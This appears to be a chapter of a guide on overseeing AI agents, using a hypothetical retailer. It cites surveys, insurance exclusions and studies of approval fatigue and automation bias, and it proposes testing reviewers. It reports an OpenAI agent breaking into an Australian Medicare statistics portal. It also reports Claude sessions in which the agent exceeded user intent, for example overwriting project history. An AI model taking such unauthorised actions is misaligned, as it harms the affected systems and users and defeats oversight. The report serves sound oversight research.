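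*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission and found that the companies had themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. The incidents come mostly from press coverage, but the retailer should still expect to hear about a public failure from a customer or journalist, and it will need its records and a named owner ready by then.

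### What consumers say about shopping agents

The British regulators' report on consumers and AI, which followed the DRCF's public *Call for Input* (2026), reports that 66% of consumers trust AI to compare prices and 11% trust it to place an order. According to Lewis Silkin, it also reports that 60% would stop using a shopping agent after one mistake.

The first two figures match a YouGov survey of Britons, which also found that 30% trusted AI with customer service, such as delivery updates or problems with an order. That is closer to the refund agent's job. The 60% figure matches ACI Worldwide's *Six in Ten UK Consumers Would Stop Using an AI Shopping Agent* (2026), for which YouGov surveyed 2,080 adults online in June. ACI sells payment software, and its press release recommends approvals and spending limits for agents.

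ACI also asked survey respondents who should be accountable for refunds when a shopping agent makes a mistake. About 54% chose the company that built the agent, and 9% chose the retailer. This would do little to protect a retailer that runs its own refund agent, because its customers see only the shop's name and consumer law makes the shop responsible anyway.

Surveys like these record what people expect to do, and the answers vary a lot:

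- Almost half of British shoppers would let AI buy for them, according to a survey for the payments company Adyen that The Independent's *Almost half of UK consumers would trust AI to shop for them* reports.
- Seven in ten consumers told Riskified, which sells fraud prevention, in late 2025 that they were at least somewhat comfortable with agents buying for them. A quarter later 55% were not comfortable, according to HomePage News' *Consumer trust lagging adoption for agentic AI*.
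- Some 24% of American consumers were comfortable buying through AI and 10% had done so, in a Bain survey that The Paypers' *Bain & Company issues report on consumer trust in AI-driven commerce* describes.

Opinion probably didn't change that much between the surveys. They asked different questions, using the words "trust", "comfortable" and "would let", and most respondents had never used a shopping agent. Bain's 10% is the only figure here about something people had already done, and it relies on their memory.

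The 60% figure is a poor forecast of lost customers because someone who stops using a shopping agent may still buy from the same shop by hand. Suppose the refund agent wrongs 365 customers a year, each worth £40 a year in profit, and 60% of them leave the shop. The retailer loses £8,760 in annual profit. If it has 400,000 customers and a news story drives away 1% of them, it loses £160,000. Both departure rates are guesses, but the comparison shows why publicity could cost far more than the mistakes.

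The retailer could replace the guesses with its own data by comparing repeat purchases when staff corrected a wrong refusal within a day with repeat purchases when the correction took weeks. The comparison would be fairest between customers with similar buying histories.

Consumers want to know who is responsible. Newswav's *Almost half of UK consumers would trust AI to shop for them* reports that 34% of respondents to the Adyen survey said knowing who was responsible for a wrong purchase mattered most in trusting AI to complete a purchase. Another 32% wanted to be able to review and cancel the purchase. The regulators' report also found that consumers expect human oversight to be able to change the outcome.

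### OpenAI at the Sydney hearing

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary committee for the agent's break-in to the Medicare statistics portal in June and for the company's slowness in reporting it. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he said the breach "should not have happened" and OpenAI "should have handled our response better".

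The committee asked why OpenAI hadn't gone straight to ministers. Kwon answered that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. The mistake is understandable for engineers, but a named incident owner with a contact list could have prevented it. Kwon said OpenAI would now notify anyone affected even before it fully understood an incident.

OpenAI's delay in warning about the break-in drew criticism as harsh as the break-in itself. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had called the breach unacceptable, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that he was also deeply disappointed by the late warning. OpenAI could describe the break-in as an accident by an unreleased model that exposed no patient records, but it could not explain the delay that way because its own employees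 had decided when and how to send the warning.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI was reviewing tests back to November 2025 for other breaches and would support mandatory reporting. In Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*, the consultant Des Viranna objects that the commitments came "only when a parliament asked for them". That criticism is slightly unfair, since OpenAI had already given New South Wales a much faster warning the week before the hearing.

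It is hard to tell how much the affair harmed OpenAI. The Australian government set up a taskforce and is considering further regulation. A JWS Research survey found that 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity, but it took place in August, before the public knew of the breach. Repeating the survey would show whether opinion had changed, but not how much of any change was due to OpenAI's conduct.

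### Whether the damage lasts

Researchers often measure the cost of an incident to a listed company with an event study. They estimate how the share price would have moved given the rest of the market, and subtract that from the actual movement:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return.

If the shares fall 3% on a day when they would normally have fallen 1%, the abnormal return is −2%. The sum of the abnormal returns over several days is the cumulative abnormal return.

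Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that the failures reduced the companies' value. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports an average short-term loss of 21.04%, but this covers only five American firms, so one company in trouble for other reasons could produce much of the average. The same study found a loss of only 0.13% over three days across the financial industry.

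Research on cyberattacks suggests some caution about estimates of how AI failures affect the market. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, a preprint by Marechal, Celeny and colleagues, examined incidents from 2012 to 2022. Unlike earlier research, it found no statistically significant effect across the market after correcting for the extra volatility around such events and for the tendency of shares to move together. AI failures may differ from cyberattacks, but similar corrections could shrink the AI estimates too.

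Even a reliable event study covers only days or weeks, so it can't show whether customers came back. The change in share price also reflects expected fines, repair costs and lost sales, and only part of that is reputational. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research by Jiang and colleagues that found smaller share-price reactions when a company had already disclosed the relevant AI risk. Investors may have already allowed for the risk, or companies that disclose more may be better able to absorb a failure.

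*RealHarm* (2025), a collection of publicly reported failures of language model applications, found reputational damage in almost 90% of cases. In about a fifth of those, the deployer suffered severe consequences, often having to take the system offline. Examples include DPD's chatbot and a chatbot at a Chevrolet dealership in California, which a visitor persuaded to agree to sell him a car for $1. Because the collection includes only failures that became public, it can't show how often a failure harms a company's reputation.

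According to Mondaq's *What Corporate America Fears About AI*, 38% of S&P 500 companies cite reputational risk from AI in their filings, more than any other AI risk. But listing a risk doesn't show that a company has lost any customers. Oxford Economics describes the language in these filings as generic and says it reveals little about how often incidents happen or how severe they are.

Lasting reputational damage from AI incidents is asserted far more often than it is shown. There is evidence that some companies had short-term losses and that some products were withdrawn. An organisation deciding how much to spend on oversight shouldn't assume that one public mistake will drive its customers away for good.

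### What liability policies now exclude

Until recently, most business insurance didn't mention AI, so whether a policy covered an AI failure depended on its general wording. Insurers call this "silent AI". According to the law firm Fenwick, insurers are now addressing AI explicitly, sometimes by covering it but more often by excluding it.

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording that many American insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for general liability insurance, which mainly covers injuries and property damage that a business causes to others. The examples in the table assume the retailer's American policies contain these exclusions.

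| Form | What it excludes when generative AI is involved | Claim the retailer might have to pay itself |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation | A customer follows the agent's bad advice on descaling a kettle and burns her hand |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | The agent wrongly tells a courier that a customer is a thief |
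| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under a separate products policy | The own-brand heating app starts a fire |

The exclusions are short and broadly worded. Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of form CG 40 48, removes cover for injury "arising out of" generative AI, and the products form published the same year uses the same phrase. According to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from Big "I", an American association of insurance agents, the definition covers systems trained on data that can create "content or responses", including code. An agent built around a language model would almost certainly meet that definition. The retailer could still argue that faulty wiring caused the fire, and American courts often resolve an ambiguous exclusion in the customer's favour, but the retailer would have to make that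 argument after the loss.

The exclusions matter less for the retailer's other losses, because general liability insurance doesn't normally cover mistaken refunds and usually leaves job applicants' discrimination claims to separate employment policies. The retailer therefore also has to check its cyber, professional and employment policies for AI exclusions.

There is no good public count of policies that contain the new forms. Verisk reported great interest from insurers, and the broker Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* describes CG 40 47 as beginning to appear. It warns that the resulting gaps can also affect compliance with contracts. For example, a shop's lease may require liability insurance that the exclusion has narrowed. MoneyGeek's *Your Business Insurance May Have Dropped AI Coverage in January 2026* says many small business owners don't know their policies may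 include these exclusions, so the retailer should ask its broker about them at each renewal.

### Cover for agents and what an underwriter needs to know

Some insurers sell cover for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London that can pay for legal claims over an AI tool's failures. It pays only if the tool performs worse than the insurer initially expected, so an ordinary mistake isn't enough. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, launched the same year with a plan to audit agents against its own standard, AIUC-1, and then insure them. The market is young, and Lerner (2026), in *Insurers, brokers adjust as AI exclusions emerge*, was still describing the first notices of explicit AI cover in April.

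An underwriter, who decides whether to insure a risk and at what price, needs to estimate how often the agent will cause a loss and how large each loss could become. There is no standard questionnaire for agents, but those estimates lead naturally to questions like these about the refund agent:

| Question | Evidence from an oversight structure | What it helps to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| How much can it pay without approval? | Limits per payment and per day | The largest sudden loss |
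| How soon would somebody notice a fault? | Review schedule and alerts | How long a loss would continue |
| Who can stop it at night? | A named person and the date of the last test | Whether the loss stops once somebody notices it |
| How often does it make mistakes? | Results from random samples | How frequent claims will be |
| What has changed since the last renewal? | A record of new models, tools and permissions | Whether past results still apply |

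Suppose the product-code fault, which costs £7,350 with weekly checks, occurs once every two years. A retailer that checks weekly then loses an average of £3,675 a year, and one that takes 54 days to notice the fault loses £28,350. An insurer that can't tell which of these retailers it is insuring may charge both for the higher loss or refuse to cover either.

Answers on an insurance application also have to be true. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked an American court to cancel a cyber policy held by International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. The company had said it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. After a ransomware attack, Travelers found that the company used it only for the firewall, and the company agreed to the cancellation. A retailer risks the same outcome if it tells its insurer that a person approves large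 refunds but its staff leave the agent on auto-approve.

Britain's Insurance Act 2015 requires a business to give the insurer a fair picture of the risk, including what a reasonable search of its own records and staff would reveal. A retailer with no inventory of its agents would struggle to do that. If it misstates the risk deliberately or recklessly, the insurer can cancel the policy and keep the premiums. If the mistake was innocent or careless and the insurer would only have charged more, the insurer can reduce the claim in proportion:

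payment = claim × premium charged ÷ premium it would have charged.

Suppose the retailer pays £10,000 for cover, but the insurer would have charged £16,000 had it known that nobody monitored the agent at weekends. On an £80,000 claim, the retailer would receive £50,000 and have to pay the other £30,000 itself.

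## Testing whether people can oversee agents in practice

The retailer can truthfully tell its insurer that an employee approves every large refund, even if she approves them without reading them. Her approval protects the retailer only if she would refuse a bad refund. Researchers have begun to measure how often people refuse bad requests, mostly from coding agents, and the results are poor. Anthropic used its own results to argue for letting software make most approval decisions.

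### People and software judging the same commands

The comparison appeared in the August 2026 announcement in which Anthropic made auto mode the default for subscribers, so the company was defending its own product change. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment instead of on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no harm.

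The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier, the second model that checks an agent's actions, blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
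|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone. As Willison points out, the classifier would still have allowed 11% of the dangerous commands. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed. An organisation therefore shouldn't assume that an inattentive person will catch what an automatic check lets through.

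With this many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two points. The bigger uncertainty is how closely the test resembles real work. The testers had no data of their own to lose, so they had less reason to read carefully than a developer working on their own database. But they also knew they were in a study, which might have made them more careful than usual.

Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for this test, either for the people or for the classifier, even though a reviewer who refused every request would have scored 100%. Its earlier test gives one for the classifier, which blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Claude Code at Anthropic (about 40). But the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases (about nine) in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the action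 as approved by the user. For example, it could treat a request to clean up a pull request as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic wrote then that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". The August test doesn't contradict that, because it measured how people usually review rather than how well they can.

The testers also did worse in longer sessions. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation, but Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group or how it chose when the dangerous prompt would appear. Testers who clicked through quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, which would explain part of the drop.

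The 97% approval rate that Anthropic also cites is weak evidence of carelessness, because most prompts are for harmless commands and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too.

Anthropic's data from real use are harder to interpret. The company had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. Manual sessions can also include commands that nobody reviewed. For example, a user's rule allowing any Python script applies in manual mode but not in auto mode.

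### When people do better

An independent experiment found much better reviewers. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited Americans who didn't work in software and had them supervise a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. The final sample of 113 people worked under one of three arrangements:

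| Arrangement | Who decided | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | The participant judged all 18 actions | 59.6% |
| Automated check first | A model allowed 8 actions and sent 10 to the participant, including all 7 unrequested ones | 53.9% |
| Rules set in advance | The participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action | 39.6% |

Participants who reviewed every request blocked unwanted actions at more than four times the rate of Anthropic's testers, but under far easier conditions. Each request described its effect in plain language, the session took about 11 minutes, and more than a third of the requests should have been refused. The unrequested actions were also milder than a dangerous command, and some participants may have liked them. Nearly 90% of those who reviewed every request let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight.

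The automated check in this experiment sent every unrequested action to a person, but participants approved 46% of them, so sending the actions for review didn't help much.

The group that set rules in advance did worst, mainly because people avoided deciding ahead of time. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came back to them. Yan added some participants to this group after the first random assignment, so the gap between the groups is less certain than it would be in a fully randomised trial. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, including those who blocked least, so the retailer can't find out whether its reviewers are effective by asking them.

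### Why people miss bad requests

Psychologists studied how well people oversee automated systems in cockpits and clinics long before AI agents existed. They found that automation bias includes following a usually reliable machine's wrong advice and overlooking problems it fails to flag.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students perform a simulated flight task, some with a computer that prompted them when something needed attention. The aid made students worse at noticing events shown on their own instruments. When it failed to prompt them, they responded correctly to 59% of events, compared with 97% for students who had no aid.

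Expertise reduces automation bias without removing it. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms alongside ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Radiologists at every experience level were right about 80% of the time when the suggested rating was right. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right about 20% of the time and very experienced ones about 45%. The recruiter checking the hiring agent is in a similar position if she sees its score before reading the application.

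People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. This probably explains part of the gap between the two experiments on agents. It also means that a reviewer can miss a larger share of an agent's mistakes as the agent improves, because she sees fewer mistakes and stops expecting them.

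Some oversight failures come from the approval prompt rather than the reviewer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little to judge by, because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. Someone who approves a routine-looking setup script, for example, also approves whatever code is inside it. Training reviewers to concentrate harder wouldn't have helped those users.

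The agent's own explanation can also mislead a reviewer, and most human reviewers get the agent's summary first. Anthropic designed the classifier not to read Claude's messages, so that Claude couldn't persuade it to make a bad decision. In tests, the classifier did worse when it could see those messages and the results of earlier actions.

### How developers oversee agents at work

Experiments measure a single decision, while oversight at work also includes instructions, planning and later checks. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. They found four kinds of oversight:

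- **Control in advance**, such as listing things the agent must never delete
- **Planning together**, often by splitting the work into small pieces
- **Monitoring** while the agent works
- **Review afterwards**, which the developers discussed most

The developers rarely monitored their agents. One said of the steps between the request and the result, "I don't care what it does in between." They noticed problems from rough signs, such as an agent running for an unusually long time. This should worry any organisation that relies on a human on the loop, because people who can monitor an agent may not do so.

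Some developers took shortcuts when reviewing the agent's work afterwards. They checked its plan and assumed it had followed it, accepted code because it passed tests, or skimmed the changes. Several trusted the agent most with work they knew least about. One released a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier, adding, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." Others were strict. One read and approved every line because colleagues relied on his understanding of the code.

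Twelve of the 17 developers interviewed worked at Microsoft, the researchers' employer. The interviews took place in mid-2025, when the developers were mostly giving agents small tasks. Small tasks need less monitoring, so the finding may not hold for agents that run for hours, though people seem unlikely to watch a longer run more closely.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely people checked a request depended on its risk and scope, their familiarity with the agent, and time pressure. The researchers warn that software shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because fatigue could also produce them. A product that offers to stop asking after a run of approvals may do so just when the user has stopped reading the requests.

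A high volume of work strains even willing reviewers. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

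| Pull requests that received | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept writing about three commented reviews a month, while approvals without comment doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of careful attention and to have approved the extra work with little scrutiny.

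Code quality didn't obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a fix than with a new feature. This supports the view that much of the lost human review was unnecessary. But He and colleagues caution that these measures miss security flaws, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain. The company also had generous budgets and enthusiastic engineers, so other firms may not manage the change as well.

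A larger set of projects shows a similar decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed between 54,000 and 162,000 completed pull requests per quarter and found that human comments per thousand lines of code fell both for pull requests with signs of AI and for those without. AI-written pull requests typically had a human review rate about 8 percentage points lower than others. This gap disappeared when each contributor was given equal weight, so a few very active contributors probably account for it.

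Developers disagree about whether people should keep reviewing the code that agents write. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one camp that sees human review as the bottleneck and another that wants people accountable at every step. The software company StrongDM tells its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Removing human review is easier to defend for code than for decisions to reject job applicants.

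### Green's case against oversight rules

A law that requires human oversight may do harm if people are poor overseers. Ben Green argued this in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), which surveyed 41 policies and found that they relied on people to catch errors and biases, though the evidence suggested people couldn't do so reliably. In his view, such policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency can adopt a doubtful algorithm because a person will supervise it, and when the algorithm does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

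Suppose a retailer's hiring agent rejects good applicants with career breaks, and a recruiter approves 200 rejections a day. The retailer could easily point to her review, whereas without her it might have had to prove that the agent was fair before using it. She will also be the one who signed the rejections.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review that justification before the agency went ahead.

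One reply is that accuracy isn't the only reason for human oversight. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a Polish legal commentary published by In Principle, acknowledges doubts about whether people can oversee machines that may exceed their intellectual abilities. It explains that European lawmakers gave people primacy anyway, out of respect for human autonomy. A rejected applicant may reasonably want a person to answer for the decision even if software would have made fewer mistakes. But as Green points out, this reply doesn't help her if that person never looked at her application.

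A second reply is that the law has changed since 2022. A recruiter who only clicks through a system's outputs wouldn't meet the standards that Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act set for overseers. But neither article requires anyone to measure how many bad outputs she catches, so a deployer could satisfy them on paper with a training certificate.

Green's criticism is therefore strongest against untested oversight. It doesn't show that people can never oversee agents, and Yan's participants stopped most of the unrequested actions when they had short, clear requests. Green's remedy also fits the existing rules. An organisation could test its reviewers before relying on them, and delay or narrow the agent's use if they fail.

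### Whether an automated reviewer counts as human oversight

Some vendors may propose letting software do the overseeing instead. This raises no legal difficulty for most coding work, which the AI Act doesn't treat as high-risk. But the Act requires that "natural persons", meaning human beings, can effectively oversee high-risk systems such as the retailer's hiring agent.

One argument for counting an automated reviewer as oversight is that Article 14 is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If software stops 89% of dangerous actions and people stop 14%, requiring human reviewers would defeat that purpose. The article also lets the provider build oversight measures into the system. The Act's recitals mention built-in constraints that the system can't override, and a classifier that blocks actions fits that description well. On this view, the people who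 write the classifier's rules and handle the actions it blocks are the overseers, and the classifier is their tool.

The wording of the EU AI Act counts against treating a classifier as the overseer. The European Commission's consolidated text of Article 14 gives the five abilities to the people assigned to oversight, and Article 26 says that they must be natural persons. Software also has no authority of its own, and a court can't question it about its reasons. A classifier is itself an AI system that makes mistakes, so somebody has to oversee it. If it and the agent run on related models, they may make the same mistakes.

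An automated reviewer can help make oversight effective, but it can't be the person the law requires. Article 14 doesn't require a human to approve each action in hiring, so the retailer could replace some approval clicks with an automatic check, provided that a trained recruiter can still follow the agent's actions, reverse them and stop the agent. The retailer has no human oversight if nobody reads the classifier's log.

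Other laws are stricter. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a rejection is still a solely automated decision if one program makes it and another checks it. The British and Californian tests also depend on whether there is a human reviewer.

No regulator appears to have ruled directly on automated reviewers. The EDPS's conditions for an overseer, such as suitable intentions, describe a person, and the CMA expects people to review agents' work, but the FCA's wording about real-time controls could include automated ones. A firm that wants to rely on a classifier should ask its regulator before launch and shouldn't describe the classifier to customers as human review.

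The 89% figure wouldn't apply to the hiring agent in any case. Anthropic's classifier checks for destructive actions, leaks and steps the user didn't authorise. Unfairly rejecting an applicant is none of these, because the retailer asked the agent to reject people.

### How to test an organisation's own reviewers

The retailer can't learn from published results how well its own staff review refunds, but it can find out with the method Anthropic used. Airport security has long used this method. Software adds images of weapons to X-ray scans of real bags and records whether the screener reports them.

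Suppose 50 large refunds a day wait for approval. The retailer could run the test like this:

1. **Write the bad requests.** Two experienced employees agree on refunds that a reviewer should refuse, such as one for more than the customer paid or one to a different card. Some should be obvious and others subtle.
2. **Make them harmless.** The payment system must ignore a planted refund even if the reviewer approves it.
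3. **Tell staff that tests happen, but not when.** The results should be for improving the process. If staff expect punishment for a miss, they may start refusing good requests.
4. **Plant them rarely and at random.** Two a day among 50 real refunds gives 60 in 30 working days. Chance should decide which reviewer gets each one and how far into her session.
5. **Add some unusual but valid refunds**, to count how often reviewers wrongly refuse.
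6. **Record each decision**, with the reviewer, the position in the session, the time taken and whether she opened the order.

Suppose reviewers catch 20 of the 60, or 33%. The 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n),

where p is the share caught and n the number planted. Here that is 1.96 × √(0.33 × 0.67 ÷ 60), or about 12 points, so the true catch rate is probably between 21% and 45%. The retailer would need about 340 planted refunds to reduce the margin to 5 points. But even the low estimate is informative, since a rate anywhere in that range means that reviewers miss more than half of the bad refunds.

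The margin of error is much wider when the results are split into smaller groups. With six reviewers, each sees about ten planted refunds, so the margin is nearly 30 points, too wide to rank them fairly. If reviewers caught 13 of 30 planted refunds early in their sessions and 7 of 30 late, the drop would be 20 points, give or take 23. Fatigue or chance could explain that drop, and the retailer would have to keep testing to find out.

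Approval rates and decision times come free with the logs and can prompt a closer look between tests, but each has an innocent explanation.

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers approve nearly everything | The agent rarely makes mistakes | Compare with catches of planted refunds |
| Decisions take a few seconds | The requests are short and clear | Time a careful colleague on the same requests |
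| Catches fall late in the session | The late cases happened to be harder | Let chance set the positions, and plant more |
| Refusals of valid refunds rise | Staff have guessed that a test is running | Plant fewer, over a longer period |

The approval rate is especially uninformative. If 15 of 1,500 real refunds are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them, only one percentage point less than a reviewer who approves everything unread. Review times need to be compared with how long a proper check takes. Yan's participants took about eight seconds per action and still blocked most of the unrequested ones, but eight seconds would be far too short for a refund that takes three minutes to check.

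The catch rate also lets the retailer estimate how many bad refunds its reviewers missed. If they refused 5 real bad refunds during the same 30 days and they catch a third of all bad refunds, there were probably about 15, and the retailer paid 10. Given the margin of error in the catch rate, the total could be anywhere from 11 to 23, and chance variation in the 5 widens that range. The estimate assumes that planted refunds are as hard to spot as real bad ones. If the planted ones are easier to spot, the retailer has paid more bad refunds than it thinks.

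Testing the recruiter takes more preparation, because the right answer is often disputable. Two other recruiters could read past applications without seeing the agent's decisions, and the retailer could use only those from applicants both would clearly have invited to interview. It would remove the names and show her the applications as rejections awaiting approval. These clear cases are easier than the borderline ones she usually sees, so the test will probably overstate how often she catches wrong rejections in her normal work.

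Where a person only watches the agent, there are no approvals to count. The retailer can instead give a copy of the refund agent a fault, such as the changed product codes, and measure how long the person takes to notice the fault and then to stop the agent.

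## Deciding which actions need a person and setting up oversight

A reviewer who catches a third of bad refunds is worth paying to check £900 refunds but not £9 ones. The retailer therefore has to choose which of its agents' actions she reviews. It also has to limit what the agents can do without review, because no person will check most of their work.

### Listing the agents and naming their owners

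An organisation can't oversee agents it doesn't know it has, so the first step is to list them. Each entry records what the agent is for, which accounts and tools it can use, which model it runs on and who is responsible for it. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a security vendor's executive, recommends a similar inventory. The list should include agents built into purchased software, such as an accounting package whose assistant can now pay invoices.

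The manager whose work the agent does is usually a better owner than someone in IT. The head of customer service can tell whether refunds are right, while IT can tell only whether the software is running. PwC Singapore splits the work this way for a tool that drafts reports, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). One person is responsible for whether the tool suits its purpose, a technical team builds and monitors it, and specialists approve its reports.

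The list is out of date if login records or software invoices show an agent that isn't on it, or if an agent's owner has left without being replaced. An agent that uses an employee's login is also a warning sign, because the records can't show which of the two acted. IMDA recommends giving each agent its own identity, issued from one central system.

### Sorting the actions

The retailer then breaks each agent's work into actions and asks three questions about each one.

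**Reversibility** is whether staff can undo the action, at what cost, and until when. Safin and Balta point out that this depends on the action, not on who authorised it. A mistaken payment is just as hard to recover if a manager approved it. The retailer can, however, give staff time to cancel a payment by having the agent create it as pending, to be sent to the bank in the evening.

**Reach** is how many people or how much money an action can affect. It can differ between uses of the same tool, such as sending an email to one customer or to 400,000.

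An action has legal effect if it changes what somebody is entitled to or owes, such as rejecting a job applicant or accepting a supplier's terms.

Dayos, which sells software for automating office work, did something similar before its own agent began handling IT requests. According to a case study that IMDA published, the company scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review the agent's work. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, and a reviewer checks a selection afterwards. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem but an engineer must approve the fix. The agent doesn't handle the last 10%, which include security changes. Dayos reports lower licensing costs but no error rates, so the case study doesn't show how well the sorting worked.

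Teams deciding which actions need human approval can easily forget to ask whether a person could realistically review them. Even a dangerous action can be a poor candidate for requiring approval if the reviewer couldn't tell a good request from a bad one.

Staff often misjudge which actions need a person when they classify tools instead of actions. If they mark "send email" as low risk, for example, that label also covers a hiring agent's rejection emails.

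### Choosing approval, supervision, sampling or prohibition

Each action then gets one of four treatments:

- **Approval before** (a human in the loop) suits harm that happens at once and is hard to undo.
- **Supervision during** (a human on the loop) suits harm that builds up slowly enough for someone to notice and stop it.
- **Sampling after** suits mistakes that staff can correct once they find them.
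- **Prohibition** suits actions that the agent never needs, or whose harm would be severe and hard for a reviewer to foresee.

For the retailer, the result might look like this:

| Action | Can staff undo it? | Reach and legal effect | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | There is nothing to undo | One customer's data | Sampling after |
| Pay a small refund | Yes, until the evening | One customer, little money | Supervision during |
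| Pay a large refund | Yes, until the evening | One customer, more money | Approval before |
| Refuse a refund | Yes, if the customer can reach staff | May deny a legal right | Sampling after |
| Label a customer a likely fraudster | Only in part, since staff may already have acted on it | Affects every later claim | Approval before |
| Change a customer's bank details | Rarely in time | Can redirect money | Prohibition |
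| Invite an applicant to interview | Yes, with an apology | One applicant | Sampling after |
| Reject an applicant | Often not | Decides her chance of the job | Approval before |

A person can supervise an agent without watching it constantly if the software alerts them to problems, such as refunds per hour doubling or the agent trying to open an account it isn't authorized to use. The agent is unsupervised if those alerts go unread for a day.

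The agent can also ask for help when it is unsure. Safin and Balta call this escalation and distinguish it from a checkpoint, which pauses the work at a fixed step however confident the agent is. Escalation handles unusual cases that nobody listed in advance, but it doesn't catch mistakes the agent makes confidently, so the retailer also needs checkpoints for large refunds and rejections.

### Matching reviews to the people available

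Suppose the retailer's agents take 20,000 actions a day, counting every lookup, message and payment. All numbers in this example are illustrative. If a person spends 20 seconds on each action, reviewing them all takes 111 hours a day, or about 15 people's work. That is about twice the 56 hours that the refund agent saves when people check only the largest refunds. Each reviewer would also decide more than 1,300 requests a day, and reviewers tend to catch less as a session goes on.

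If 0.8% of the actions are irreversible and only those need approval, a person has to review 160. At three minutes each, the reviews take 8 hours, or about one person's workday, and the reviewer has nine times as long for each decision.

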